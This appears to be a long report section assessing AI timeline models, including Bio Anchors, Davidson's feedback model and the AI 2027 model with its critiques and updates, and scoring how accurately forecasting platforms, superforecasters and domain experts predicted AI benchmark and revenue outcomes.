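In Astral Codex Ten's comment section, one reader suggested that social pressure had largely settled the 2050 answer in advance, and that a better figure for algorithmic progress would only have led to offsetting changes elsewhere in the model. Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice because only one suitable study existed. The reader pointed out that the 2022 update shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that a careful person could have used the same model in 2020 and published a much earlier date, though not that anyone manipulated the numbers.

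### Was it the trend or the anchor?

Alexander blames the trend. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later model that used the same anchors, the model gave 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes". But that only compares the model with other forecasts. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet check whether training it takes 10³⁴ FLOP or a thousand times more or less.

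*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* blames the anchors. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which have no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. A method that produces such a figure may have produced other bad ones, and averaging bad figures doesn't help. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Bio Anchors, also aimed his main criticism at its "ecumenical" approach.

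Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This is true in the table, where the medium-horizon anchor is near the middle. But the result depends on the weights, which Cotra set by judgment. The six anchors are in effect six forecasts by the same person, so averaging them would not remove an error they share.

Cotra also assumed that the methods of 2020 were about 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) less efficient than the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays David Schneider-Joseph's observation that this figure came from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about AI in 2020. A 300-fold increase takes more than six years at Cotra's growth rates and about two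 and a half at the measured one.

Faster growth makes errors in the anchors matter less. The long-horizon anchor needs 100,000 times more computation than the short-horizon one, which separates their dates in the table by 13 years at the slower growth rate and by five at the faster one. The trend is the part that demonstrably failed, and correcting it also hides much of any error in the anchors. The lifetime anchor is the only one anyone can rule out, because at the measured rate developers passed it in about 2025 and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed.

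The computing power used in training may also be becoming a less reliable measure of AI progress. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they were very unsure. Models still improved, partly because they used more computation on each answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* takes this as support for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, who had objected that some new method would upset the calculation long before 2050. Alexander considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm.

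### Adding AI that does AI research

Cotra's trends continue at rates fixed in advance. If AI systems start doing AI research, algorithms should improve faster, which would make the systems better at research, and so on. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that includes this feedback loop.

Davidson divided research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. If AI did 20% of the work without using any staff time, the same staff could do the remaining 80% and get 1.25 times as much done. At 90%, they would get ten times as much done if nothing else held them up. The model then calculates how much this research effort improves software, using a formula from economics in which each improvement takes more effort than the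 last. Better software raises effective compute, which allows more automation, and the cycle repeats.

Alexander reports that the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and the AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's own settings. With updated data, the model points to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Correcting the growth rates moved the date about as much as adding the loop had, or more. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

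### The model behind AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with its own timelines model. The model was based on METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete, rather than on comparisons with the brain. It was meant to forecast when the "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers, at 30 times the speed and in many copies.

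In one of the model's two methods, the 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance that the doubling time stays the same and about a 40% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They also chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters, chose ten years, and another chose six weeks. They then shortened the predicted time to reach that horizon to allow for AI speeding up research.

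*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the code and mainly criticizes the curve with shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes T months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. As n grows, this total approaches T/0.1, which is 45 months when T is 4.5. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months, wherever it started. The table shows how long each curve takes before any allowance for AI research, counting a work year as 2,000 hours.

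| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 work weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 work years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 work years | 234 months | 45 months |

The last row comes from a reader's test of the full simulation. Even when it started with AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, the simulation gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder and a most likely date in 2026. On this curve the forecast depends on the 4.5 months and the 10%, and hardly at all on how capable AI is today. The 10% had no stated basis and no range of uncertainty. At 5%, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45.

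AI Futures Project argues for such a curve on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. Its forecasters also guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. METR's data could not show whether the guess was right.

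Lifland, replying for Kokotajlo as well, accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. One correction was that a graph the team had shared did not show a typical run of its model. The team had also argued that faster growth was more likely because companies were releasing models sooner after training. titotal showed that, if anything, the shorter delays made faster growth less likely, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but defended guessing at factors without data, since leaving a factor out is also a guess. He still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

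*The practical value of flawed models*, an independent response, accepts much of the critique but still defends using such models. Its writer had already set the probability of the faster curve to about zero when trying out the code. Readers can change an assumption this way in a published model, but not in a forecaster's intuition. Most readers, however, saw a graph and a date, and few opened the code.

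### The replacement and its updates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model. It still uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding. It then projects computing power, research staff and the speed-up from AI, and runs many simulations with different settings.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model had predicted January 2027 if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they stayed constant. The group broke down the five-year gap between January 2027 and the new date.

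| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI helping with research | about 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | about 1 year |

The first row covers two mistakes. The old model left out diminishing returns, so a team working twice as fast would have made progress twice as fast forever. A bug, which readers of the first version had no way of knowing about, also exaggerated how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding. The group attributed more of its change in view to better modelling than to new evidence, and only 0.6 years of that change clearly came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

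Forecasters also use judgment after running the model. Lifland moved its median about a year and a half later, mainly to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo mostly trusted the model over an intuition that the date was nearer. Replacing the model's curve with a plain exponential moved Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation five years later, to 2034.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecast back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the reason was faster growth in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At a steady four-month doubling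 time, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

In mid-2026 the group added two other ways of setting the threshold, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

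Estimates of the current uplift vary widely. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 4 times, while a METR study measured one of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low. A starting uplift of 4 gives 13 months, and one of 1.2 gives 33 months.

The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This is a weak reason because the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and all three use the same projections of computing power. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift settings.

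By November 2026, the group expected AI to be able to replace a company's entire research staff during 2027. If that happens, the faulty April 2025 model will have come closer to the right date than its corrected replacement, though partly for the wrong reasons.

### Predictions that can be scored already

No transformative model or automated coder has arrived, so the dates from Cotra's, Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's models cannot yet be scored. Sarma and colleagues want independent bodies to test such models as rigorously as climate models are tested, partly by comparing predictions with outcomes as they come in. The inputs are the easiest to check, and Cotra's error was clear from the growth rates decades before 2050.

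The models also imply a path for time horizons. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run in which the April 2025 model reached superhuman coders in March 2027. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace in the model's best-known graph, which the team originally published with an error.

That typical run also put the 80% horizon at about three work weeks by the end of 2026. This is probably too high, because METR's November update put the best 50% horizon at about one work week, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

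The overall speed-up AI gives to AI software research is harder to score because nobody has a settled measurement of it. It is smaller than the coding uplift because limited computing power also slows research. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the overall speed-up to be behind schedule at the end of 2025, mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early that year. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

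## How accurate have forecasting platforms been on AI questions?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but people on forecasting platforms also answer questions about what AI will do over the next year or two, and many of those questions have resolved.

### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters estimated the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth measures robustness, or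 how often a system still recognises images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset after someone has altered them to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the pooled forecast's 90% range. If the ranges had been sound and the four errors unrelated, two or more misses would have happened only about 5% of the time. Progress fell short of the forecast only on the robustness benchmark. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly while safety properties were not. But the shortfall was under four points on one test, and the result stayed inside the 90% range.

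The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. That path is close to a straight line on the logit scale, so they weren't making the mistake Todd later admitted, of thinking in percentage points. But they expected scores to rise much too slowly. In the first year, the score rose almost four times as much on the logit scale as they had forecast, nearly reaching the 52% they expected for 2025.

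Almost all of that rise came on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, when Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics. The record went from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Even then, the forecasters would have underestimated the pace of progress, because they had not expected a score like Minerva's until 2025.

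The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the $5,000 prize for each benchmark covered four years of questions and came to about $20 per question for each participant. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the MMLU result. Lifland hadn't reached the limit on MATH and thought the result would very probably have been far outside the forecast anyway. *Personal forecasting retrospective* reports that Lifland came 70th of 146 in the contest despite missing badly on two questions, which the crowd also missed very badly.

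Low pay and a clumsy interface can't explain the error in a second forecast that Steinhardt commissioned. He paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members earned a high hourly rate and could draw any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026, and it reached that level in 2022.

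Steinhardt had been surprised by how high the crowd's 2025 figure was. He suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, though none had recorded a prediction. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Some evidence supported a wider range of outcomes. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. That example is easier to pick in hindsight, but a forecaster who had looked up how scores rose on other new benchmarks would have taken a sudden jump more seriously.

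### The 2023 round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasons. A year later he compared them with pooled forecasts from Metaculus and Hypermind, and with forecasts by the superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT.

The best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. Metaculus's forecasts were similar but a little more bullish, which made them slightly better because Steinhardt had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH. Hypermind did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside its range. Its forecasters had a month more information than Steinhardt, and he had already said publicly that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low. He estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already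 have achieved 74.2%.

The XPT had questions about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for 2024. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. If Metaculus was right about 2024, the chance of exceeding a well-placed 95th percentile would have been about 5%. For Steinhardt's own 95th percentile on MATH, it was 7%.

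His ranking put Metaculus and himself about level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind.

The ranking is fragile because only two benchmarks had resolved, Steinhardt placed the two XPT groups by using one forecast to grade another, and he was also judging his own forecasts. His written reasons offer some support for his place near the top. Most of the improvements he had listed did contribute to the higher scores, though he had missed that larger models would also train on more data.

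The contest's rules also affected the outcome. The paper that set the MATH record described a technique that added about ten points, but it relied on training data that the rules excluded. A few weeks later, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running its own code, which the rules also excluded because MATH is a test without calculators. Under looser rules, the June 2023 result would have been about 80%, high in the distributions of forecasters who had seemed accurate.

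### Metaculus against a coin toss

Metaculus has more resolved AI questions than Hypermind's contest, but people have disagreed about how accurate its forecasts on them were. In 2023, critics put the community's Brier score on yes-or-no AI questions at 0.237, which they described as near chance. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of its AI questions, and it scored the full set of 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical questions.

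| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted and extremised forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Naive baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The naive baseline is 50% on yes-or-no questions and an even spread over the allowed range on numerical ones. The community's score was 17% lower than the baseline on the yes-or-no questions and 44% lower on the numerical ones. The 44% figure overstates the forecasters' skill, because an even spread is easy to beat if the question writer chose a wide range.

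Metaculus also simulated how much the Brier score could vary by luck. It treated the community's average probability on each question as the true probability, drew random outcomes many times, and scored the same forecasts each time. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated by construction, but they scored worse than the actual score of 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations, so that score does not prove poor calibration.

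The disagreement is also partly about when to score forecasts. Metaculus averaged scores over the whole time each question was open, so a forecast that stood for two months counted twice as much as one that stood for one month. Scoring the community's forecast at a fixed time before resolution makes the community look less accurate.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community's Brier score, AI | Community's Brier score, all topics |
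|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.145 |

On this evidence, the community's forecasts of AI events half a year or more ahead were about as good as a coin toss. But the evidence covers at most 21 questions, and the lower rows include only questions that stayed open for a long time. The weighted and extremised forecast did far better on the same questions. Its score at six months was 0.119, half the community's, whereas over the full set of 64 questions its score was only about an eighth lower. Some of the advantage in the smaller set is probably luck.

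### Did forecasters expect too much or too little?

In 2021, Charles Dillon, a forecaster and volunteer researcher, checked whether Metaculus's forecasts on AI questions tended to err in one direction, which inaccurate forecasts don't always do. Dillon used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer had become obvious.

The community forecast 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. Its probabilities implied that about 17 would resolve yes, but only 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of so few resolving yes. But AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, so Dillon treated this as weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. On 16 numerical questions, half of the results were faster than forecast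 and half slower. Only two fell in the middle half of the community's distribution, where about eight would be expected, so the forecasters were overconfident in both directions.

Questions about when something will happen are harder to score. Six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than the community expected, but this isn't strong evidence that the community was too cautious. When questions are about distant events, those that have already resolved are bound to be mostly ones where the event came early. Dillon also found that only two of the five events the community had given at least a 75% chance of happening by then had happened.

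Open Philanthropy (2023) provides a larger test. In 2019 it commissioned 111 questions about AI progress and offered prize money for the forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved clearly. Metaculus's weighted forecast had a mean log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. On this version of the log score, higher is better, and an even spread over the question's range scores zero. Forecasts by a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts on an older set of AI questions averaged 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions that had resolved.

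About 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored better than an even spread of probability over the possible outcomes. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds sometimes scores worse than an even spread, so this result is better than it sounds. For the sum of two dice, such a forecaster would beat an even spread only two times in three, because the even spread gives too much probability to rare totals such as 2 and 12 and so scores better when they come up. Many of the questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so forecasters could not use the last year's news.

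Neither the length of that wait nor the number of forecasters made a measurable difference within the tournament. Each question had at least 25 forecasters, and some had about 100. The lack of effect from adding forecasters is less surprising if most of the benefit of pooling comes from the first 30 or so people, after which the remaining errors are ones they share.

Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. When Open Philanthropy split the questions by subject, it found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

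The questions are only weak evidence that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while attention and real-world effects lag behind. The computing questions included forecasts of the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers in a six-month period can depend on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

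When the forecasters were too bullish, they tended to be so by a wide margin. The result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th, whereas well-calibrated forecasts would have put it between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The worst misses had no obvious common cause, and none depended on a result published just before the deadline, as the MATH forecast had.

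### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The benchmark underestimates in Steinhardt's contest and the Metaculus tournament come from 2023 and earlier. AI Digest's survey for 2025 is a more recent test, and most of its answers came after a year in which progress had visibly sped up. Some respondents also gave an 80% range, and the last column of the table shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

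| Question | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
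| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the range figure for that benchmark may refer to the lower number.)

The benchmark medians were much closer than Hypermind's had been, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard had answered before the announcement. On FrontierMath, the median before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% above, according to Epoch AI. The overall median was almost perfect because it combined guesses that were too low with guesses that were too high. A survey that opened a few weeks later would have looked less accurate on that question, even though its respondents would have known more.

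The ranges were also fairly well calibrated. Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of them contained the outcome, close to the 80% respondents were aiming for. But only about a third of the people who answered a question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The hundreds of ranges were also all scored against the same seven outcomes, which makes them a much weaker test of calibration than the same number of ranges on different questions.

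Respondents did worse on risk. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its own models in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for a similar rise for autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without people), and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The medians' Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to distinguish skill from luck.

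Respondents' comments make it fairly clear why the weapons forecast failed. A model could reach OpenAI's "high" level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to somebody with only basic training. Many respondents argued that models wouldn't create new kinds of threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But these respondents overlooked or dismissed the second criterion, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met. OpenAI also rates its own models, so forecasters have to predict both what a model can do and what OpenAI will conclude about it.

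The revenue forecast was the furthest off, with actual revenue almost twice as high. One reason is that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) with total revenue for 2025, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the error. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the yearly total.

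By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern, perhaps because they think about AI more than most people do. A few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the biggest problem, thinking that job losses or fears about safety would push AI up the list.

### What 2026 looks like so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up its own development. Submissions closed on 25 January, and most of the questions can't be resolved until the year ends.

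Interim figures for other forecasts suggest that revenue has exceeded expectations again. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion by July. The same panel mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the measured figure was 5.7%.

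A forecaster who corrects for past underestimates can overshoot. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd now thinks may be too high, though still inside the stated range.

### Who answers

None of these pools is a random sample. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. A median of this group's forecasts will reflect those views, even if it is computed carefully.

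On short-term questions, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast faster benchmark progress than the others did, but the difference between the two groups' scores was not statistically significant. Those who expected a longer wait scored slightly higher. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. Among the well-known participants, Ajeya Cotra came third out of 413 and Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st.

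Who takes part affects a forecast more on distant questions, where people's general outlook influences their answers more. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A platform that pooled forecasts from anyone who chose to take part could have published any date between 2028 and 2037, depending on how many participants came from each group.

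Some of the best-informed people don't submit forecasts. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT declined to answer the MMLU questions because they had seen GPT-4's result months before the public did. Others argued that a prediction market should welcome such people, since the aim is the most accurate price. But employees and testers usually must keep results confidential, so a public pool on AI will often lack information the companies already have. This may be one reason pools so often fail to predict jumps in AI performance.

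### The moving date for general AI

The best-known pooled forecast in the field is the date on Metaculus's question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The question has four conditions, one of which requires general robotic abilities, so software alone can't satisfy it. In 2020 the community's median was around 2070, and by December 2024 it was 2031. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki stored in February 2026 shows April 2033. On 5 December 2026, the forecast was 29 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters.

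The wait was therefore about seven years in February 2026 and less than three and a half in December. Nobody can score these dates yet, but they can't all have been good forecasts. The 2020 date and the current one differ by 40 years, and a forecaster who had properly allowed for fast progress in 2020 would have been unlikely to need so large a revision so soon. It is plausible that events since 2020 really did surprise the forecasters, but that would also mean their current date could move a long way.

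Some forecasts have also moved later. Metaculus has a separate question about when a weaker form of general AI will arrive. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that in 2023 the community expected it in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had predicted in early 2020. The community later pushed that date back.

A pooled forecast date can also change because new people join. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so people who joined after ChatGPT's release can shift the median even if nobody from 2020 has changed their mind. The published date doesn't show how much of a shift came from newcomers and how much from people revising their forecasts.

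The pool is also not independent of other forecasts. The question's page lists the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, which predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027, as a key factor. Forecasters who move their dates earlier because of it are partly repeating that group's judgment, so agreement between the pool and the AI Futures Project is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

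## Do superforecasters or AI experts predict AI better?

In the largest direct comparison, which began in 2022, domain experts predicted AI more accurately than superforecasters, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Their forecasts have since moved closer together, and both groups have continued to underestimate AI progress. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on elections, wars and economic figures that resolve within a year or two. Domain experts know the technology, but few of them have any forecasting record.

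### How the tournament worked

The comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, so only some of the experts worked on AI. The questions ranged from benchmark scores in 2024 to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

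The participants worked in four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then joined mixed teams. In the last stage, each team could also read another team's arguments. Many of the questions won't resolve for decades, so the institute couldn't reward accuracy on them directly. It paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and who correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

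Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither superforecasters nor experts had materially changed the other group's views. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The format may be part of the reason. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback took more than a week to arrive. By then, the participant had forgotten the details of the question.

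The experts were also an unusual group. According to readers of the announcement who quote the full results, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider AI one of the biggest risks of the century. People who already expect AI to matter a great deal will probably forecast faster progress than the average AI researcher. The experts' XPT results are therefore weak evidence about the rest of their profession, whose forecasts appear at the end of this section.

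### Four AI results

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH and MMLU are the mathematics and exam benchmarks from Steinhardt's contest, and QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts. The last row concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

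| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four, though each result surprised them too. Steinhardt's ranking of forecasts for 2023 also put the XPT's AI experts ahead of its superforecasters.

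How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four questions count as four independent tests. If they do, and each result is treated as a yes-or-no event, multiplying the ratios in the last column shows that the outcomes were about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'.

But three of the four are scores of the same kind of system on different exams. One new language model can raise all three in a day, as GPT-4 nearly did in March 2023, and the systems that won gold were language models with further training in reasoning. A forecaster in 2022 might have thought language models had a 10% chance of improving very quickly, and given about 10% to each result because rapid improvement would bring all four. If that improvement came, the forecaster would have four bad misses on record. A well-calibrated person should expect this one time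 in ten, whereas four unrelated misses at 10% should happen one time in 10,000.

If the four results were effectively one event, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of two to four. The true factor is probably between that and 65, because Olympiad gold also depended on new training methods, which a forecaster could have doubted while expecting good scores on the other three questions. That is enough to prefer the experts on AI questions of this kind, but far from enough to show which group forecasts AI better in general. The four questions also aren't a random sample of the 38, which included other indicators of AI progress, because the institute was describing results that had surprised people.

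Timing affected both groups, because forecasting closed at the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. At that point it still took some effort to see what a language model could do.

### Why the experts' lead disappeared

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields scored nearly the same. The gap between the most and the least accurate group was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and the 57th percentile, and wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

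The experts must therefore have done worse than the superforecasters on other questions, and they did so on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

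The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where change came faster than almost anyone expected, and less accurate on climate technology. One explanation is that people tend to specialise in a technology they believe in and then work among others who believe in it too, while superforecasters learn to start from how slowly most things change. If that is right, the tournament results reflect which fields happened to speed up between 2022 and 2025 more than which group has better judgment. Choosing between the groups would then require knowing in advance whether a field was about to speed up, which is much of what the forecasts are supposed to tell us.

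The two groups will be tested again in 2030, when Question 51 resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, and the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he hasn't.

### People against two simple rules

The XPT also tested the methods this report compares, because the institute scored participants against two algorithms, one that forecast no change from the current value and one that extended the current trend. An individual's forecast, with written reasons, is the closest thing in the tournament to a narrative forecast, the median of all answers is a pool, and the trend rule is an extrapolation model.

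Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either algorithm. The median forecast beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which would put it at roughly the 84th percentile of participants if scores follow a bell curve. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

These results resemble what Tetlock found with political experts decades earlier, but this time many of the participants had been selected for accuracy and had months to confer. The results are also consistent with how averaging works, since pooling forecasts couldn't remove errors that the participants shared, such as too much faith in green technology.

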